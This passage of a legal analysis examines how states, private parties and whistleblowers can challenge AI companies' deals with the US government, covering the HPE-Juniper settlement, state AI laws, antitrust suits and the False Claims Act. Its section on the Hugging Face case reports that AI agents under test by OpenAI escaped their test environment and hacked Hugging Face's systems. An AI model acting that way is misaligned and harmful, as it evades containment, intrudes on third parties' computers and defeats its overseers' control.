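Twelve states and the District of Columbia asked to join the case in October 2025, and Judge Casey Pitts agreed in November. He held in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Intervention* (2025) that the states had no automatic right to take part, because they could bring their own suit against the merger. But he used his discretion to admit them because he thought they would help him judge the settlement. HPE argued that the federal government already represented the public. Pitts replied that Congress had passed the Tunney Act because it doubted that the government always did so in antitrust settlements.

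Pitts did not have to decide whether the states had standing, because Ninth Circuit precedent does not require it of a newcomer that seeks the same relief as an existing party. The states had adopted the government's original complaint and wanted the same remedy, to stop the merger. This rule makes joining a case much easier than starting one against the government.

The states then had nearly three months to demand documents and question witnesses. PYMNTS reported that Pitts gave them part of the record the government had collected before the planned trial, because it would help them assess how strong the original case was. But on 8 January 2026 he refused to make HPE and Juniper stop combining their businesses during the review. *States Hit Discovery Roadblocks In HPE Merger Fight With DOJ* (Atkins, 2026) reported that in February he ruled that HPE did not, for the time being, have to reveal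 who was bidding for the assets it had to sell.

The refusal to pause the integration probably did more to protect the merger than any other interim ruling. The companies had completed the purchase within days of the settlement, so each month of review gave them more time to merge staff and products, which made the deal harder to undo.

### Why the judge approved it

The states' evidence convinced Pitts that both HPE and the government had broken the Tunney Act's disclosure rules. HPE had not disclosed that Schwartz had spoken to Mizelle and Woodward, or that he and an HPE executive had met officials from the CIA and the Pentagon. The government had told the public that its only alternative was a trial, though it had also considered a much larger sale of assets, the investment plan and a promise not to raise prices for a year.

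Pitts approved the settlement anyway on 12 August 2026. He reasoned that the disclosure failures had done no lasting harm, because the states had uncovered the missing information. He also held that he could not reject a settlement only because of how the parties had reached it.

Pitts accepted that blocking the merger would have been better for competition. But he thought the government might have lost at trial, partly because HPE and Juniper would together have about 27 percent of the market, and the Supreme Court's presumption against a merger starts at around 30 percent. He also thought that even a small buyer might use Instant On or the software licence to grow into a competitor. He gave most weight to the possibility that the Justice Department would drop the case if he rejected the consent decree. The Tunney Act requires a judge's approval for a consent decree but not for a dismissal,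 so the merger could then have gone ahead without any conditions.

The Sling's *The Fatally Flawed HPE-Juniper Decision* (2026) objects that this comparison would justify almost any settlement, since even a trivial concession is better than an abandoned case. The article, by a Tunney Act scholar whose work Pitts had cited, also argues that catching a rule-breaker does not undo the breach. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the settlement was "approved under duress", according to the Daily Journal's *HPE's $14B Juniper acquisition wins federal court approval* (2026). MLex's *'Politically motivated charade' on HPE-Juniper should end now, US DOJ official says* (2026) reports that an unnamed Justice Department official replied that no customer had objected to the settlement, and dismissed the states' challenge as a "politically motivated charade".

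The objection about the comparison is strong, because under Pitts's approach, the less willing the government is to fight, the easier it is to get a weak settlement approved. But he had no power to make prosecutors go to trial, and if he had refused, the public might have lost the few concessions HPE had made. The best argument for refusing is that the department would have had to abandon its case openly, after the evidence about the lobbying had come out. If the administration minded the criticism, it might have negotiated better terms.

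The states still obtained sworn testimony about how officials made their deal, which almost no other challenger to an executive AI deal has done. They also kept the right to sue HPE themselves, because federal antitrust law lets a state ask a court to undo a merger that harms its residents, and nothing in the settlement prevents this. By August 2026, though, HPE had owned Juniper for more than a year.

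### Why most AI deals never reach a judge

Nearly all the AI deals of 2025 and 2026 began as negotiations, not antitrust lawsuits, so the Tunney Act did not apply to them. The government did not need a judge's approval to buy its Intel shares, collect a duty on chips or accept the Joint Commitment, so states had no court proceeding to join.

The government can often settle a dispute without a judge approving the terms, even when there is a lawsuit. If Anthropic and the Pentagon settled their dispute over the supply chain designations, they could normally agree to dismiss the cases without asking the judges to approve the settlement. The Federal Trade Commission, which also polices mergers, can settle through its own administrative orders. It opens these orders to public comment but does not have to submit them to a court.

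A state would have its best chance of challenging a deal if the Justice Department sued to stop a large AI company from buying a competitor and then settled. The department could still drop the case or decide not to bring one, and the HPE ruling may encourage it to threaten to do so. The Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) reports that lawyers interviewed after the ruling asked whether the act still had any practical effect. It seems to, because without it the public would have learned much less about the HPE settlement, though the act is more reliable at exposing bad deals than at stopping them.

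### A federal deal does not bind the states

A state attorney general who sues the company is enforcing state law and doesn't have to prove that a federal official did anything wrong. Usually the attorney general doesn't have to show that the state lost money either. The case normally belongs in state court, where federal standing rules don't apply.

The company's agreement with the federal government is rarely a defence. Volkswagen paid billions of dollars to settle federal claims that it had fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests. Ohio and two counties in other states then sued over Volkswagen's updates to the software in cars already on the road. The Ninth Circuit allowed the counties' claims in 2020 and Ohio's supreme court allowed the state's in 2021, because the federal Clean Air Act did not rule them out. The Ninth Circuit recognised that the company might face enormous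 further liability, but left it to Congress to prevent that.

A federal agreement can override state law if it has enough legal authority behind it. In *Coventry Health Care v. Nevils* (2017), the Supreme Court held that the government's contracts with health insurers for its employees overrode a Missouri insurance rule, because Congress had provided by statute that they would. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), it held that the President's agreements with foreign governments over Holocaust-era claims overrode a California law. The Joint Commitment and the AI testing agreements are neither agreements with foreign governments nor contracts to which Congress has given special force, so a company could not use them to excuse a breach of state law.

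### Broken safety promises

Every state has a consumer protection law that forbids deceptive business practices, and attorneys general have long used these laws against technology companies. In 2022 Google paid $391.5 million to settle claims by 40 states that it had misled people about how to stop it tracking their location. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals. Texas alleged that Pieces had probably misled the hospitals by advertising an error rate below 0.001 percent. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose more about its products' accuracy and risks.

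An attorney general could use the same laws to give a voluntary pledge some force. Suppose a company that signed the Joint Commitment hires its auditor on time but, in February 2027, advertises its model to hospitals as "independently audited" before the auditor has started work. That claim is false and would probably matter to a hospital choosing a model. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the advertising and impose a penalty for each violation, whatever the White House thought of the company's progress.

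A state would find it harder to sue a company that had simply missed its deadline for hiring an auditor. A broken promise is not necessarily deceptive, so the state would usually have to show that the company never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it after breaking it. Accurately describing weak safety controls is not deceptive either. Many states also forbid "unfair" practices, which can include honest but harmful conduct, but a court might hesitate to use such a general word to decide how a developer should test an AI model.

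### The frontier AI laws in California and New York

Two states have passed laws that impose more specific duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

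SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. This could make part of the Joint Commitment legally binding. If a company's framework repeats its promise to the President that an external auditor will check its controls, California can penalise the company if the checks aren't done. The company could avoid this by keeping its framework vague, or by publishing a weaker version with a justification.

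Whether a company has broken SB 53 can depend on how it worded its own safety framework. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could not sue, so it asked the attorney general to investigate.

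New York's attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for later ones. The act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Those fines are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue, and the computing threshold may miss a capable model trained more efficiently. The reporting duties may matter more, because the Joint Commitment includes nothing equivalent.

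### Federal efforts to override state AI laws

Congress can override (preempt) state law when it regulates interstate commerce. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and supporters failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that winter.

Trump then tried to pressure the states directly. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on consumer protection and child safety. In April the Justice Department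 joined a suit by xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. Congress has not enacted a general override, so the California and New York laws stand unless a court strikes them down.

The President cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force needs a legal argument that a judge will accept. It could argue that one state is in effect regulating the whole country's AI industry. The Supreme Court weakened that kind of argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. A free speech claim may be a greater threat to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. California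 would answer that a plan for preventing a catastrophe is closer to an ordinary product safety disclosure than to an opinion on a political controversy.

If Congress adopted the White House's proposal, how much an attorney general could still do would depend on the law's exact wording. A state could probably still sue a developer for lying to its customers, but might no longer be able to penalise a developer for ignoring its own safety framework.

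## Can private parties sue the firm instead of the government?

Private parties can often sue an AI company, but usually not for breaking a promise it made to the government. They need a legal right of their own, such as a stockholder's right to see company records or an injured person's right to compensation. Suing the firm avoids some of the hardest problems with suing officials, because enforcement discretion doesn't protect a private company and the plaintiff doesn't need a final agency action. But the case is about the company's conduct, so the government's side of the deal usually stays in place.

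### Promises that only the government can enforce

An outsider might argue that the firm made its promise for the public's benefit, so members of the public should be able to enforce it. Contract law sometimes allows this, if the government and the firm meant the outsider to have that right.

The main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Astra USA, Inc. v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Federal law caps what drug companies may charge hospitals and clinics that mostly serve the poor. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers a company's drugs only if the company signs a standard agreement with the health department to respect those caps. Santa Clara County in California, which ran several of the clinics, sued Astra and eight other drug companies for overcharging them. The statute gave the county no right to sue, so the county based its claim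 on the companies' agreements with the government.

The county had good reason not to leave enforcement to the government. The department's inspector general had estimated that clinics and hospitals overpaid by $3.9 million in June 2005 alone. The Supreme Court ruled against the county without dissent. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the agreements only repeated what the statute required and left nothing to negotiate, so a suit to enforce them was in effect a suit to enforce the statute. Congress had also barred the department from disclosing companies' prices, and a clinic would need those prices to prove an overcharge. Ginsburg took the ban as a sign that Congress had not expected clinics to sue.

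*Astra* applies most directly to AI deals that restate existing law, as OpenAI's Pentagon contract largely does in its limits on surveillance. The Joint Commitment is different because no federal statute requires AI companies to hire safety auditors. A plaintiff would still have to show that the President and the companies intended to let outsiders enforce it, and Trump's description of it as "morally binding" suggests that they didn't intend for anyone to enforce it. The testing agreements look more like contracts, but they let the company decide whether to make improvements, so a developer that ignored a flaw reported by government testers probably wouldn't break any promise.

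The Court left open whether an agency could write a contract that outsiders may enforce. So officials could add a clause letting a hospital harmed by a model sue the company over a missed audit. Companies would resist, and an administration that depends on their cooperation has little reason to insist.

The café's neighbour is in a similar position. If the owner promised the park agency to shut the windows at midnight, the neighbour probably can't sue over that promise. She can still sue over the noise itself, because nuisance law protects her whatever the owner promised the agency.

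### What stockholders can find out

A stockholder who can't sue the government for a company's losses, as in the AIG case, may still be able to sue the directors on the company's behalf for accepting the deal. Delaware law gives directors wide freedom over business decisions, but they breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly make the company break the law, even if doing so is profitable, or deliberately ignore warnings about a serious risk.

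Stockholders usually begin by asking for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and sue if the company refuses. On 14 January 2026, the day Trump signed the proclamation imposing the duty on H200 chips, two Nvidia stockholders sued in Delaware for records of its agreements to pay the Commerce Department a share of its chip sales to China. *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026) reports that they allege unlawful agreements and possible conflicts of interest. Neither side appears to have announced a ruling or settlement since.

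Delaware had made such requests harder in March 2025. According to the law firm Reed Smith, stockholders can now normally see only nine kinds of formal record, including board minutes, materials directors received and annual financial statements. To get anything else, such as executives' emails, they must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential to their purpose.

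These limits could matter a lot in the Nvidia case, because Huang and Teter dealt with officials personally. The stockholders have a good chance of seeing any written briefing the directors received on the payments, but there may not be one if Huang told the directors about the terms by phone. When a company lacks certain formal records, such as minutes, a court can order substitutes, but only as far as the stockholder's purpose requires.

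The first ruling on the new rules, *Moran v. Unation* (December 2025), was fairly generous to the stockholder. Robert Moran, a former chief executive of the events platform Unation and its largest outside stockholder, won access to board papers, tax returns and an extra year of accounts. The judge held that a request need only make clear why the stockholder wants the records and what kinds of documents to look for. But Unation had not defended the case, and Nvidia can afford to contest every category of records requested.

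Even with the records, the stockholders would struggle to win damages from Nvidia's directors. The ban on licence fees restricts the government, not the company that pays, so the directors could argue they broke no law. Teter also testified that Nvidia never paid the 15 percent, so there is little loss to recover. The H200 duty probably cost the company money, but a judge would likely see it as the price of entering a lucrative market.

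Other stockholders have sued over different matters. On 18 November 2026, Steve Schnipper sued Nvidia's current and former directors on the company's behalf, alleging that they misled investors about its connection to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the US government has been investigating Megaspeed since late 2024.

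Stockholders may have a stronger claim when directors neglect safety. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing stockholders used a records request to obtain more than 600,000 pages, then sued the directors. In 2021 a Delaware judge let their main claim proceed because they had plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. Federal regulators had certified the plane, but that did not excuse the directors. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case, and the company agreed to appoint another director with safety expertise. Stockholders could make a similar claim against an AI developer's directors if the board never set up the safety committee the company had promised the President. They would probably have fewer documents to support it than Boeing's stockholders had.

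### The subscribers' suit over a slowdown

Customers and competitors can sue when companies agree to restrict competition, and federal antitrust law triples any damages. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

The subscribers' case rests largely on the events of 12 September, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei published an essay that day urging AI companies to slow down together, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed. The subscribers argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. No court appears to have ruled on the claim yet.

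Private plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving that the companies made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just companies acting alike. Executives who publicly endorse an idea have not necessarily promised one another to delay a model. But these executives answered a rival's proposal within hours, which is stronger evidence than most plaintiffs have at the pleading stage.

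If the companies did agree to slow down, their concern for safety would probably not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful.

The subscribers may also have signed away their right to a class action. After hackers attacked Mixpanel, a data analytics company that OpenAI used, customers brought a proposed class action against both firms. OpenAI asked the court to send each customer to individual arbitration under its terms of use, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the plaintiff who filed the case dropped it in May 2026. OpenAI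 could also ask for individual arbitration in a case brought by the subscribers.

### When government involvement protects competitors

Amodei's essay acknowledged the antitrust risk and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Whether government involvement protects an agreement among competitors depends on what form it takes:

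- Companies may ask the government for rules together. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways did not break antitrust law by campaigning jointly for legislation that would hurt lorry companies. The subscribers say they have no objection to AI companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).
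- Informal approval from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price, and argued that federal officials knew and approved. The Court answered that Congress had set out a procedure for obtaining immunity and the companies had not followed it.
- Congress can authorise cooperation. The Defense Production Act gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out a "voluntary agreement" under government supervision. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure in 2020 so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic.
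- Close regulation can displace antitrust law. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors could not bring antitrust claims over how banks sold newly issued shares, because the Securities and Exchange Commission already supervised those sales. No federal agency has comparable powers over the development of AI models.

The President's signature therefore doesn't exempt the Joint Commitment from antitrust law. The companies probably don't need an exemption to monitor their models and hire auditors, since neither promise restricts prices or output. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. The antitrust risk would rise if the companies used their regular meetings on safety standards to agree to hold back a model.

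A competitor could also sue if the signatories used a shared standard to exclude it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private standards body and vote against approving plastic conduit. Many state and local governments adopted the body's code as law, but the Supreme Court held that the code's adoption did not protect the steel companies from antitrust liability.

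### The Hugging Face case

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish a record of what the agents had done and to commit $100 million, but did not sue (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), the group Vivian Dong works for, sued OpenAI instead on 29 September, the day the company signed the Joint Commitment.

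LASST filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court in its own name, not as a class action. It seeks an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through AI agents, and it seeks no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later, and that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. California's computer crime law applies to anyone who "knowingly" enters a system without permission. A state law in force since January bars OpenAI from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but OpenAI can still deny that it knew. Resuming testing is evidence of carelessness, but LASST may need more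 to prove knowledge.

Plaintiffs face a similar problem under federal law. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue and has a provision on reckless damage. Under that provision, the damage can be reckless, but a plaintiff must still prove that the defendant intended the unauthorised access.

LASST bases its own claim of injury on the dozens of hours its staff diverted from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In federal court, the mifepristone decision would probably defeat that claim. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), California's supreme court held that a doctors' association could meet the injury requirement of the state's Unfair Competition Law because its staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. LASST is suing under the same law. An advocacy group that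 can't challenge the Joint Commitment in federal court may therefore be able to sue one of its signatories in a state court.

### How a pledge can help an injured person

Suing the firm is simpler for people with direct injuries, because they don't have to prove what federal officials would have done under a stricter policy. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman on behalf of teenagers and adults, alleging that the company released its GPT-4o model too early despite internal warnings (MLex, *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts*, 2025).

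The same is true of the hospital whose records criminals stole using an AI model. If it sued the developer, it would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this led to the theft. The developer would blame the criminals, so the hospital would need to show that such a crime was foreseeable.

A federal pledge could help the hospital prove negligence. Courts compare a company's conduct with what a reasonable company would do, and a promise by six leading developers to hire outside auditors is some evidence that audits are reasonable. The promise is not conclusive either way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tugs didn't carry radios, but the appeals court held the owner responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that kept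 a weak pledge could therefore still be negligent. If the developer broke its pledge, the hospital would still have to show that an audit would probably have prevented the theft.

A pledge can also become a public claim about a product. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist sued Nike over statements defending working conditions at its suppliers' factories. California's supreme court held that state law on false advertising could apply to those statements, and Nike later settled for $1.5 million. Since 2004, private plaintiffs in such cases have had to show that they lost money or property. A business that paid more for an AI model because the developer falsely advertised it as independently audited could meet that test. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state's suit also alleges misleading statements about testing.

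Military contracts can protect a company from this kind of liability. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that only the manufacturer knew about. OpenAI might use this defence if the Pentagon had specified the feature that caused an injury. A developer would have a much weaker argument if CAISI had only tested its model, because CAISI would not have specified the design.

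### Why the government's side usually survives

A court that rules against the firm can award damages, order the firm to hand over documents or make it change its conduct. The court will rarely cancel the deal, because judges are reluctant to set aside a contract when one of the parties to it is not part of the lawsuit. In *Lomayaktewa v. Hathaway* (1975), members of the Hopi tribe tried to cancel a coal company's lease of tribal land. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the tribe had signed the lease but was not part of the suit and could not be forced to join it. An outsider who sued only Intel to undo the government's shareholding would face the same objection.

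A private case can still produce an opinion on whether a deal was lawful. For example, a Delaware judge deciding whether Nvidia's directors acted in bad faith might have to consider whether the Commerce Department had authority to demand the payments. The judge's conclusion would not bind the department, but a company that later sued the government could cite it.

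## Can a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf?

A whistleblower can sue an AI company on the government's behalf if the company cheated the government out of money, even if the whistleblower was not personally harmed. The False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers defrauded the Union army, allows these suits. Lawyers call them qui tam suits and the person who brings one the relator. But the act is aimed at companies that deceive the government, so it is little use against a deal that officials knowingly made, even an illegal one. The Justice Department can also usually get a relator's case dismissed.

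### From sealed complaint to payout

Suppose the café owner, who owes the park agency a tenth of revenue for the late permit, takes in $900,000 over a year but reports a total of only $600,000 in four quarterly statements. The agency receives $60,000 instead of $90,000. The café's bookkeeper has seen the real accounts and decides to sue.

The bookkeeper files the complaint under seal, hidden from the public and the owner, and gives the Justice Department a copy along with the evidence. The department has 60 days to decide whether to join, although judges often grant extensions that last for years. If the department joins, it takes charge of the case; otherwise, the bookkeeper can continue the case alone.

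A company that loses must pay three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each violation. The act, in the U.S. Code's *False claims*, sets the penalty at $5,000 to $10,000 before inflation adjustments, which had raised it to between $14,308 and $28,619 by 2025.

The agency lost $30,000, so triple damages come to $90,000. If the judge adds $15,000 for each of the four false statements, the owner owes $150,000. The bookkeeper gets 15 to 25 percent of that ($22,500 to $37,500) if the department joined the case, and 25 to 30 percent ($37,500 to $45,000) if it did not. The owner also pays the bookkeeper's reasonable legal fees. If the owner fires the bookkeeper for suing, the bookkeeper is entitled to reinstatement and double back pay under the U.S. Code.

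Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, breaking the previous record of 980, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam cases produced more than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The government has not collected the full $6.8 billion. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of the total came from six cases, and that judgments worth over $2.8 billion in three of them were on appeal. Whistleblowers won more than $2.2 billion in cases the department had declined to join, so a case can succeed without its help. But health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the total, and suits against technology contractors are still a small share of cases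 under the act.

### Why a relator has standing

In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), Jonathan Stevens accused his former employer, a state agency, of overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. Stevens had lost nothing himself. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had written the strict standing test in *Lujan*, held for the Supreme Court that the chance of a reward did not give Stevens standing, because someone who bets on a lawsuit also stands to gain from it. But Stevens could rely on the federal government's injury, because the False Claims Act assigns the relator (the whistleblower who sues) part of the government's claim for damages, much as a company that buys a debt can rely on the original lender's loss. Scalia also relied on the long history of such suits, which Sunstein had cited against the *Lujan* test.

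Stevens still lost, because the Court held that a relator can't use the act to sue a state. A relator therefore couldn't sue a state university that lied to obtain a federal AI grant.

For other defendants, *Stevens* removes the obstacle that stops most outsiders from challenging an AI deal. An engineer who knows that an AI company cheated a federal agency doesn't have to show that the company's model harmed anyone.

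### What a relator has to prove

A relator normally has to establish four things:

- Falsity: the company said something untrue, or left out something that made its statement misleading.
- Knowledge: the company knew this, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. The relator does not have to prove that it specifically intended to defraud anyone.
- Materiality: the falsehood had a natural tendency to influence whether somebody paid.
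- Money or property: the company asked for government money or property, or avoided a debt to the government. Lawyers call the second kind a reverse false claim.

The False Claims Act covers requests for money "whether under a contract or otherwise", so it would apply to OpenAI's Pentagon deal even if that is an "other transaction" agreement. It would not normally apply to the Joint Commitment, because a company that falsely told the White House it had hired an auditor would not be asking for payment or avoiding a debt.

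A company can make a false claim by implying something untrue. *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016) concerned a teenager in Massachusetts who died after treatment at a mental health clinic where many staff lacked the required licences or supervision. The clinic had billed Medicaid using codes for specific treatments and types of staff. The Supreme Court held unanimously that such bills can be fraudulent, because they imply that qualified people provided the care. An AI company would similarly mislead an agency if it billed for a "safety-tested model" when nobody had run the required tests.

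Vague rules make it harder to prove that a company knew its claims were false. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), relators accused supermarket pharmacies of overcharging public health programmes by excluding discounts they gave to many customers from the "usual and customary" prices they had to report. The pharmacies replied that a reasonable company could have read the phrase their way. The Supreme Court unanimously held that knowledge depends on what the companies believed when they submitted the claims, so a company's lawyers can't defend it later with a reasonable interpretation that nobody there held at the time.

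"Adequate safety testing" is at least as vague as "usual and customary", so a case about it might depend on internal emails. A developer would have a good defence if it honestly thought its tests met the contract, but not if its managers had written that the tests were inadequate.

### When officials knew and agreed

A company that told officials the truth can argue that it did not knowingly deceive them. In *United States ex rel. Durcholz v. FKW* (1999), Navy officials wanted a contractor to dredge ponds at a base in Indiana. The contract had no price for dredging, so the officials told the contractor to bill the work as excavation. The bills were inaccurate, but the Seventh Circuit rejected the relator's case because the officials had approved the billing in advance.

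Official approval can also suggest that a broken requirement was not material. *Escobar* set a "demanding" standard for materiality. Manatt's *False Claims Act* explains that if the government pays a claim in full despite knowing that the company broke a requirement, that is very strong evidence that the requirement was immaterial. Courts also consider whether the government has consistently refused to pay over the same kind of violation, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Upholds Implied Certification Liability, While Emphasizing Materiality Requirement* (2016). An agency can't make every requirement in a contract material just by labelling them all conditions of payment.

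Government knowledge was once an even bigger obstacle. A U.S. Senate report on the act's history describes a 1943 rule that barred any qui tam suit based on information the government already had. Congress repealed the rule in 1986. A relator can now win even if some officials knew the truth, for example if the company admitted a problem to an agency engineer but hid it from the person who approved payment.

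These rules make the act poorly suited to challenging an unlawful deal. When officials asked Nvidia for 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales, they knew what they were asking for, and the demand could be illegal even if nobody lied. The café's bookkeeper can sue to make the owner pay the full tenth of revenue, which would bring the agency more money from the deal. But the bookkeeper can't use the case to argue that the agency had no power to sell late permits.

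One little-used provision comes closer to covering an unlawful bargain. It penalises anyone who knowingly buys public property from an official who "lawfully may not sell" it. An earlier version referred to soldiers and sailors selling arms and clothing. An AI company might violate it by buying government records from an official it knew had no authority to sell them. But a relator who used the provision against Nvidia would have to persuade a court that an export licence is public property, and would probably fail.

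The whistleblower generally can't sue the officials either. The False Claims Act bars qui tam suits against members of Congress, judges and senior executive officials if the case relies on information the government already has.

### An AI contractor that skips its safety tests

Suppose a company sells the Department of Veterans Affairs an AI assistant for $1 million a month. The contract requires the company to test every new version for leaks of patient records, and the company certifies on each invoice that it has done so. An engineer discovers that the company stopped testing eight months ago and that managers knew.

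The engineer has a strong case because the certificates are false, the managers' emails prove they knew it, and each invoice is a request for government money. A department that handles medical records would probably care about leaks, but the company might show that officials had ignored missed tests before.

The parties would also argue about how much the department lost. The company would say the assistant worked. If the court found that an untested assistant was worth 25 percent less, the loss on $8 million of invoices would be $2 million. Triple damages would come to $6 million, and the eight false invoices would add at least $114,464 in penalties.

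NCBarBlog's *Triple Canopy and Evolving Standards of Materiality* discusses a case against Triple Canopy, a company that supplied guards for an air base in Iraq. The government alleged that the guards had failed a required shooting test and that the company had falsified their scorecards. In 2017 the Fourth Circuit allowed the case to continue, and Triple Canopy settled for $2.6 million. The court reasoned in part that the company was unlikely to have covered up a failure that did not matter. An AI company that faked its test results would face the same argument.

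Recent cybersecurity settlements are an even closer parallel. In 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had given the Pentagon a score of 104 for its security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant later told the company that the correct score was −142, but the company did not update the figure for almost a year. The whistleblower received $851,000. The same year, Raytheon and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million over a computer system that allegedly fell short of military security rules, and Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over software weaknesses in gene-sequencing machines it had sold to federal agencies. These settlements show that the Justice Department will pursue a false assurance about a technical product, but they resolved only allegations, so they don't establish how a court would rule.

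The engineer's case would be much weaker if the department had kept paying after the company told the contracting officer that it had stopped testing. If the two sides had amended the contract to remove the tests, the deal might be lax, but the later invoices would be accurate.

### A chip seller that underpays the import duty

A seller that lies to reduce the 25 percent duty it owes on chips bound for China could be sued over a reverse false claim. Suppose it imports 2,000 H200s worth $30,000 each but declares them at $24,000 each. It pays $6,000 in duty on each chip instead of $7,500, so the government loses $3 million, and triple damages would be $9 million. The seller could avoid the whole duty by falsely declaring that the chips were for an American data centre, since chips for that use are exempt.

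The False Claims Act requires an "established duty" to pay. Customs law normally creates one, but it is less clear that Nvidia had a duty to make the 15 percent payment on H20 sales. A whistleblower could point out that the act covers debts arising from a "licensor-licensee" relationship. But Nvidia's general counsel testified that no statute or regulation required the payment, and officials evidently knew that the money had not arrived.

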